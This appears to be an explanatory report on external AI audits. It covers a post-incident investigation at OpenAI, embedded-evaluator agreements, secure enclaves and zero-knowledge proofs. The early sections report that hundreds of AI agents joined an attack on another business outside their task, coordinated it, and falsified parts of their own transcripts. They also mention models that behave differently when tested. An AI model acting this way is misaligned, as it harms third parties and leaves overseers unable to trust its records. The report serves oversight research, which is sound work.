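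The seven agreed questions covered what the agents did and in what order, how they collaborated, why they joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task, and whether they tampered with their own records. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and repairs, earlier incidents during training, and a later compromise of the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on the researchers' work, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

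OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, but the researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work in general. They could also put a statement at the top of the report to warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it. In the published statement, the researchers report no such removals beyond those marked in the text.

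The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. Although the removals are marked, readers can't check whether the researchers read too much into the agents' words when they paraphrased them.

METR defends the arrangement as an excellent precedent because OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and shared more data on request. The researchers acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI but stand by their substantive conclusions.

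That honest disclosure is also the best argument against the arrangement, because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records, reviewed the text and would decide whether to invite anyone next time. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved. This adds to the doubt, because they had to infer its behaviour from records alone. However, OpenAI's influence did not keep the main facts out of the report, including the unflattering one that hundreds of its agents attacked another business.

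### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. The investigation at OpenAI shows why this is hard even when the company cooperates.

The three researchers had six days. If each had read transcripts for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. As with any automated grader, someone has to check a random sample by hand before readers can rely on the agents' counts.

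Small samples give imprecise estimates. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. That is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%.

The agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, although every falsification the researchers found was small. A log is weaker evidence if the system under investigation could write to it. An examiner should therefore ask for a second record that the system could not access, such as network logs kept on another machine, and compare the two. Even then, some activity may be missing, as a small fraction was in this case.

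Random sampling matters as much for records as for test applicants. Access to a complete register of the lender's loan files, from which the examiner can draw a random sample, may therefore be more useful than another 10,000 files that the lender chooses.

### The case for access like an employee's

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that short tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, notes that outside evaluators have usually received a model's final version shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have prevented it.

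Apollo gives three reasons for inspecting a model on the company's premises. First, a company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a model that resisted control could do serious damage in that period. Second, the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, so records of their ordinary work are valuable.

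The Hugging Face incident supports the second reason. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from each other, but they shared an internal service whose design, as METR understands it, did not keep users' activity separate. Questioning the finished model would not have revealed that.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluation. The argument is specific to companies that develop frontier models and use them internally. An examiner who only wants to measure the lender's approval gap has little reason to work in the lender's office for months.

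In September 2026 the companies appeared to agree. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that says what such promises should mean:

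1. The evaluating organisation is independent. No frontier AI company owns or governs it or gives it other significant business, and no payment depends on its findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
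4. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them, and their funding survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including the systems that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments and private conversations with relevant staff. Customers' sensitive data are an exception.

The third condition allows temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The August investigation met some of these standards, such as disclosure of its terms, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and the researchers saw far less than a senior employee could. The signatories also want embedded evaluation to supplement public transparency and wider research access, which it cannot replace.

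### Who controls publication

Evaluators had previously worked under much stricter publication rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside testers, which required them to submit any publication for written approval. Confidential information included unreleased models and their outputs, including whatever the tester discovered by using them. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so a tester who signed it would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers about the other restrictions.

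OpenAI explained that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers published after this review. It offered to pay all the testers, though some declined, and did not make payment conditional on the results. But under the excerpted terms, a tester who found a serious flaw in a version that was never released to the public needed approval to report it at all.

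METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a less restrictive procedure. Several companies gave METR their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company approved which of its non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all the companies, including the overall conclusions.

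The September promises went further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles give a company time to fix problems before publication and let it request redactions.

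A delay is reasonable if the report describes a security hole that attackers could use the next day. It is harder to justify if the report finds that the company's tests were inadequate, because no outsider can exploit that finding.

By October the promises had led to a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators who had worked inside one company could take what they learned to a rival.

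The second fear is understandable, because an evaluator who spends months reading training records may learn which methods worked and which expensive ones failed. Banning memory sticks does not remove this risk, since the evaluator can remember what would be useful to a competitor without copying anything.

One proposal in the talks would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This rule would do little harm if it applied to individuals but much more if it applied to whole organisations, because few groups can do this work and a group confined to one company could not make the comparisons in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Another proposal would have employees observe the evaluators as they work. This may prevent leaks, but the observer would also learn what the evaluators suspect, and staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Automatic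 logs of copied files would protect the company with less interference.

Cases are harder when the secret is also the evidence. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. If an evaluator found that a particular reward in training taught a model to deceive its supervisors, the company could reasonably call the reward a trade secret, but readers could not judge the finding without knowing what the reward was. A restricted version of the report, for a regulator or another expert bound by confidentiality, would at least let someone outside the company check the finding.

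### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement. The four have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
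|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems, approved researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor them and find faults | The internal activity of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), including failures its tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
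| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. It recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has provisionally agreed to do so again. Goodfire shares its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

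Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

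Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models Apollo's argument is about. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. The committee sits above the managers Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of the OpenAI organisation.

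Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project with six people on site for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the August investigation. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. OpenAI cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

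A separate rule lets Apollo publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo might establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by staff, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report when there is no record to support it.

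NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee with a complaint about management probably won't want OpenAI involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work.

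OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be true, but the pilots do not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but also concludes that they fall short of the promise. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. It has moved closer to its promise on publication, since Apollo and Transluce can disclose their terms and the effect of redactions. Under the terms in the 2025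 excerpts, they would have needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

Disagreement about scope began within weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

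One of the four claims Apollo set out to test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Records from part of one training run cannot establish that. Even with broad access, finding no attempts in a random sample of internal sessions would only put an upper limit on how common attempts are.

The same test applies to Anthropic's pledge as to OpenAI's, because "embedded" can mean anything from a desk in the office to full access. Outside evaluators have already published commercially sensitive conclusions about Anthropic, so secrecy does not have to prevent publication of findings that matter to the public. NPR mentions a recent report that the company was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models, which alarmed people in the field.

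### Clauses for an inspection agreement

The forum's conditions are a good starting point, but a company and an evaluator still have to turn them into terms that someone can enforce. The disputes at OpenAI suggest the following clauses:

1. The agreement states the question and lists the systems, dates and records needed to answer it. If the evidence leads outside that list, the evaluator may ask to follow it, and the company must answer within a few days and give written reasons for a refusal. The final report lists every refusal.
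2. The company provides a complete register of the relevant records before the work begins, and the evaluator draws the sample. The company keeps the originals unchanged until the dispute period ends.
3. Evaluators may speak in private to any employee who is willing. Nobody punishes an employee for taking part, and the company has a fixed time, such as ten working days, to confirm or correct a factual statement before the evaluator may publish it as unconfirmed.
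4. The company may redact only for reasons on a closed list, like the forum's. It has to mark each removal with its reason and a date on which the restriction ends. It may correct errors of fact but has no say over conclusions, emphasis or tone.
5. Someone whom neither side controls, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, decides disputes over access and redactions within a fixed period. An appeal to the company's own executives is not enough.
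6. If a redaction removes evidence that a conclusion depends on, the complete version goes to the board and to a public authority with a duty of confidentiality. The same applies to findings about unreleased models, but the evaluator may always publish a general conclusion about how serious they are.
7. The company gets time to repair a flaw that others could exploit, with a final date for publication. If people are in immediate danger, the evaluator may alert the responsible authority without waiting.
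8. Individual evaluators may not work inside a direct competitor for a stated period, and the company pays them for any months in which this keeps them out of work. Their organisation remains free to assess other companies with different staff.
9. The company may end the agreement early only for a serious breach, such as the theft of confidential files. If it does, the evaluator may publish the reason and whatever the completed work supports.

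A company will resist the fifth and sixth clauses most, because they take the final decision away from it. Without a law that requires the inspection, an evaluator may have to accept less, as the researchers did in August. In that case, the most important right to keep is the right to publish the terms and the list of refusals, because it lets readers judge what the evaluator could not examine.

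## Running the audit on protected hardware

When outside evaluators work on a company's computers, the company can record every question they ask. This does little harm in an investigation of past events, but it can ruin a test the evaluators want to reuse, because the company may train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. The evaluators could keep their questions secret by running the model on their own machines, but then the company would have to give them the model's parameters.

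### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the same sets with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if both pairs overlap:

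$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

The second overlap concerns the auditor's queries. A lender needs some assurance that they aren't designed to copy the model. The easiest way to get it is to watch the queries, but that reveals the auditor's 400 applications, which the lender doesn't need to read.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen's cars recognised the American emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could not have written such precise software without knowing the test procedure in detail. In fields such as cybersecurity, the test questions themselves may also be dangerous to reveal.

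Some AI companies promise not to keep certain customers' queries, but an evaluator can't easily verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Keeping a test secret can also make it worse. After an early evaluation by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give evaluators more information about the model. Outsiders can't criticise a test they never see, so they suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators.

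The simplest solution, which *TRUCE* (2024) describes, is to give both the model and the questions to an intermediary. But both sides would have to trust the intermediary with everything they hand over. Protected hardware is meant to replace the intermediary with a machine.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. As long as the hardware's protections work, the computer's operator cannot read or alter the code that runs there. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts everything the enclave keeps in main memory, so the operator sees only scrambled data.

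Encryption would not help the auditor if the program inside the enclave sent the questions to the lender. Both sides therefore need to know exactly which program is running. For the lender's audit, the procedure could go like this:

1. The lender and the auditor read and approve a test program that takes in a model and 400 applications, calculates the approval gap and outputs only that number. Each builds the program and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
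2. One of them starts the program in an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computer. The system records the hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the enclave creates a fresh encryption key.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the enclave's public key and a random number the checking side has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. This signed report is the attestation.
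4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with its own. If they differ, it sends nothing.
5. The lender sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted applications. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. The program runs, releases the gap and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The comparison in the fourth step works only if everyone who builds the same source code gets an identical file. Otherwise, the hash shows that the program has not changed, but not what it does.

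Providers may also want to hide some of the code that runs the model. Trask and colleagues propose limiting hidden passages to functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. The auditor can then check the list without seeing how the provider combined the functions.

| | Learns | Does not learn | Must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | The test program and, if agreed, the result | The applications | The chipmaker, the computer's host and its own review of the program |
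| Auditor | The test program and the result | The model's parameters | The same, and the lender to load the right model |
| Reader of the report | The published result and attestation | The model and the applications | The chipmaker and the auditor's choice of test |

### Early trials

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, began with a simpler arrangement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes its 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote their analysis code using mock data, and Dailymotion approved the code before running it on the real records, which the researchers never saw. They found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because Dailymotion had to approve the code, it knew what the researchers were asking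 and could have refused to run the analysis.

In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial took 28 minutes, but transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it, even though they were all on the same call. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the institute could see the model's architecture.

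Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured the cost more carefully. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave that could not use a graphics processor (GPU). They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a GPU:

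| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, so nearly all of the difference comes from running without a GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7, which matches the table's figure for the ordinary processor.

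The compressed model also scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the full one, so an auditor who tests a compressed copy can't assume the results apply to the original. The lender's scoring model is probably small enough that even a basic enclave could run it uncompressed on 400 applications.

### The Gemini pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first such tests in which both sides had real secrets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, ran in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before.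 Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts on content harmful in Singapore's context.

AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies themselves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, gives no scores, so readers learn nothing from it about how safe Gemini is. It also omits the running time and cost.

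The report acknowledges several gaps in the protection. Rewriting Google's proprietary code with public functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to an approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to compare its hash. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the computers, wrote code that AVERI could not inspect and vouched for the result. Its claim that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than this setup supports. The pilot probably protected the prompts from leaking accidentally into training data, which is a serious problem. An independent host and an independent verifier would have given AVERI better protection against a company determined to read the prompts.

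### Larger models and deeper access

The largest models need many GPUs, so the links between the GPUs need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's newer chips encrypt these links and that each GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, and its report on the test, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), found that protection made ordinary use of the model 6.7% slower. When the evaluators also recorded the model's internal activity, protection made it 33.4% slower.

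The overhead grew because encryption mainly slows traffic between the GPU and the ordinary processor that controls it. Normally the GPU replays a stored sequence of operations for each token after a single instruction. With the recording tool, the processor has to issue the operations one at a time, and each instruction crosses the encrypted link. On a second model, recording alone made a run 3.5 times as long, and recording and protection together made it almost five times as long. That slowdown is manageable for an audit of a few thousand prompts, so a provider can't credibly refuse this kind of access on the grounds that it takes too much computing.

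### Attacks on the hardware and the software

All of these arrangements depend on the chip keeping its keys secret, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections. In 2024, BadRAM used tampered memory modules to defeat the protection on AMD processors, and AMD responded with firmware updates. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. It recovered signing keys from Intel processors, and anyone with such a key can forge an attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop an attacker with physical access to the machine.

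That reply matters a lot for audits, because whoever hosts the enclave has physical access to it. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company and a chipmaker would have to collude to break the guarantees, but the TEE.fail attack worked without the chipmaker's help. There is no sign that Google tampered with its machines during the pilots. Still, neither the provider nor the auditor should host an enclave meant to protect the other's secrets. A guarded data centre owned by a third company is a better choice.

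According to *CloakLM* (2026), a model's parameters are stored unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. Only access controls protect them, though this memory is harder to tap than ordinary memory modules because it sits inside the chip's package.

The auditor could run the same test on hardware from several makers. To forge the result, someone would then have to break every maker's hardware, but as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a single broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

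Faulty software can also undermine sound hardware. Before WhatsApp launched its system for processing private messages in enclaves, the security firm Trail of Bits audited it and found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta has fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). If the signed measurement leaves out some of an enclave's inputs, an attacker can change them without changing the hash. Even a perfect attestation confirms only that the approved program is running, and that program may contain mistakes that both sides overlooked.

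### Leakage through the results

The test program has to release some result, and repeated results can reveal a secret piece by piece. The post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests limiting each run to a single yes or no. That would protect a large language model well, because its parameters fill billions of bits, but an auditor who chooses the applicants can work out a simple lending rule, such as a secret income cutoff, from about ten such answers.

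The lender can exploit the results too. It could load a fake model that approves only applicants from one postcode. If the approval gap is above zero, the audit set includes someone from that postcode. After enough runs, the lender could recognise the applications when the auditor sends them again. Both sides should therefore agree on the number of runs beforehand, and the lender should commit to one model before the first run.

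Limits on output are harder to set for chatbots, because evaluators usually need to read whole replies to judge them. Evaluators who study the model's internal activity also need more than one number. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives evaluators selected internal signals but not the parameters, and controls what leaves the system to limit how much anyone could extract.

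### Linking the audited model to the customers' model

An attestation from the audit covers only what ran in that enclave. The lender could load a fair model for the test and use a different one for its customers, and every signature would still be valid.

Schnabl and colleagues propose a remedy in which the audit enclave publishes the model's hash and the audit result in a public log. The provider then serves customers from a second enclave, which runs only models whose hashes are in the log. Each reply comes with a signed record that ties it to the customer's input, the model and the audit result.

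Parts of this already exist commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions are approved.

If the lender adopted the scheme, a refused applicant could give the signed record to an auditor, who would know which model had scored the application. But the record covers only the model's output. An employee or another program could override the score afterwards, so the auditor would have to compare the records with the final decisions. The lender would also need a new audit each time it retrained the model, although repeating an approved test costs little. If the provider does not serve customers from an enclave, the auditor has to rely on canaries or statistical comparisons of replies instead.

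### Computing on encrypted data

Two cryptographic methods can keep the same secrets without relying on a chipmaker. In secure multiparty computation, each side splits its numbers into random-looking shares and distributes them among several computers. An income of 50 might become 83 on one computer and −33 on another. The computers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications, and a large model needs billions of multiplications per token. The participants also have to trust that the computers' operators won't pool their shares.

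*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites a system of this kind that takes 22.1 seconds, apparently per token, with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The Amazon enclave took about half a second per token with a model of similar size. The ratio of about 40 is only a rough guide because the hardware and models differ. An enclave with a GPU would be much faster still.

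In the oblivious audit, Godinot and colleagues use homomorphic encryption only to look up stored answers. They prefer such methods to secure hardware partly because it requires trust in the manufacturer. The lender could also use the same kind of encryption to run its whole model on encrypted applications, with results that only the auditor can read, but this is very slow for a large neural network.

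If the lender's model is a weighted sum of 20 details, encrypted scoring is practical because each application needs only 20 multiplications. But if the auditor receives exact scores, it can calculate all 20 weights and the constant from 21 well-chosen applicants. To prevent this, the lender would have to apply the cutoff under encryption as well, so that the auditor receives only the decision, and that comparison takes much more computation than the sum. Homomorphic encryption also does not stop the lender from running a different model on the encrypted applications. To rule that out without special hardware, the lender would have to add a zero-knowledge proof that it used the model it had committed to.

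## Proving compliance with cryptography

Publishing a rule does not prove that anyone followed it. A rejected loan applicant who has read the lender's whole scoring formula can still wonder whether the lender used it or refused the loan arbitrarily. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a way to check this even if the rule stays secret. The decision-maker fixes its rule in advance and later proves mathematically that each decision followed from it.

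The example of a tax authority shows why a rule should be set before the cases it will decide are known. The authority has to hide its rule for choosing whom to audit, or cheats would learn to stay just outside it. But a corrupt official could pick the victims first and then write a rule that selects them. This is much harder if the authority has to commit to the rule long before the tax returns arrive.

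### Commitments

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. To make one for its model, the lender combines the file of parameters $M$ with a long random number $r$ and runs both through a hash function $H$, which turns a file of any size into a short string:

$$c_M = H(M, r)$$

The lender publishes $c_M$ and keeps $M$ and $r$ secret. Nobody can feasibly find a different model that produces the same string, so the lender can't swap models later and claim nothing changed. The string reveals nothing about the model if $r$ is long and random. Without $r$, a simple rule would be easy to guess. For example, if the lender approved everyone above an income cutoff set in whole dollars below $200,000, an outsider could hash all 200,000 possible cutoffs in moments and see which one matched.

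Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper. If an applicant later sues, the court can order the lender to hand over the model $M$ and the random value $r$, and an expert can recompute the hash to confirm that this is the model the lender committed to.

The lender might claim to have lost $r$, or might have committed to a meaningless file. A court could then punish the lender and assume that the missing model would have hurt its case, as American courts may do when a party destroys electronic evidence on purpose. But the applicant still wouldn't know which model made the decision. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because the lender can't produce one without a real model that matches the commitment.

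### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, Anna wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so 20 correct answers should convince Ben that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

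Proofs about AI models also use random checks, but on arithmetic. Software first rewrites the model as a list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Operations that don't fit this form, such as the curved functions in a neural network, become lookups in a fixed table. The lender runs the model, records every intermediate result, encodes the record as polynomials and commits to them.

If the lender did every step correctly, certain pairs of polynomials are identical. If it faked even one step, some pair differs. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a check at one random point out of $N$ misses the fake with probability

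$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{d}{N}$$

With a degree of about a million ($2^{20}$) and $2^{124}$ possible points, that is at most a negligible $2^{-104}$. The lender also mixes random numbers into the record, so the few values it reveals carry no information about the model.

The lender's software calculates the random points by hashing its own commitments, so the lender cannot know them before it has fixed the record, and the auditor doesn't have to choose them in person. The result is an ordinary file that anyone can check years later.

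### The lender's proof, step by step

In the lender's audit, the procedure could go like this:

1. The lender publishes two commitments, one to its model and one to its complete register of recent applications. For the register it hashes each application, then hashes the results in pairs until a single string is left. It can later prove that an application belongs to a register of 100,000 by revealing 17 of these hashes.
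2. The lender and the auditor each commit to a secret random number and then reveal it. The two numbers together determine which 200 applicants from each group form the audit set, so neither side controls the draw.
3. The lender runs the model on the 400 applications. With 200 people in each group, a gap of at most 5 percentage points means that the numbers of approvals differ by at most ten.
4. The lender generates a proof that it knows an $M$ and an $r$ for which both of the following are true:

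$$H(M,r)=c_M \quad\text{and}\quad \Big|\sum_{x\in S_A}h_M(x)-\sum_{x\in S_B}h_M(x)\Big|\le 10$$

5. The auditor's software checks the proof against the published commitments and the list of applicants, and accepts or rejects it.

The second step matters because insiders have tampered with random draws. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who was convicted of installing software on the computer that drew the winning numbers, and who used that software to buy winning tickets.

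The lender can no longer pass by changing a few answers, because no valid proof exists for answers that the committed model did not produce.

The auditor learns that the gap is within the limit but not how large it is, and doesn't see individual decisions or the model's parameters. But the list of operations usually reveals the number and size of the model's layers, and each further proof on new applicants reveals a little more about how the model decides. A missing proof is also informative, since a lender with a gap of 10 points in the audit set cannot produce one. A law that relied on such proofs would need a deadline, after which a missing proof counts as a failed audit.

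The lender sees the applications because it has to run its model on them. Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind therefore keep the provider's model secret, but not the auditor's queries.

### From credit scores to large language models

Scaramuzza and colleagues worked through a case much like the lender's, in which a bank has to show an auditing firm that its credit scores came from the approved model. They tested a neural network with 7,800 parameters, trained on a public set of German credit records. Proving one decision took 0.74 seconds on a desktop computer, checking the proof took 0.15 seconds, and the proof was 21 kilobytes. The model alone took 6.7 microseconds per decision, so proving a decision took about 110,000 times as long as making it. At that rate, proving the decisions on 400 applications would still take only about five minutes, and proving those on the 62,000 applications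 needed to detect a gap one point above the limit would take about 13 hours.

Those estimates cover separate proofs of single decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues did not measure a proof of the approval gap, which needs some extra work to count the approvals while keeping them hidden. They describe a system by Toreini and colleagues that calculates the gap from encrypted records on a public board. It can handle more than 1,000 participants, each of whom submits a record with a proof that it has the correct form. But a record in the correct form can still contain a false decision.

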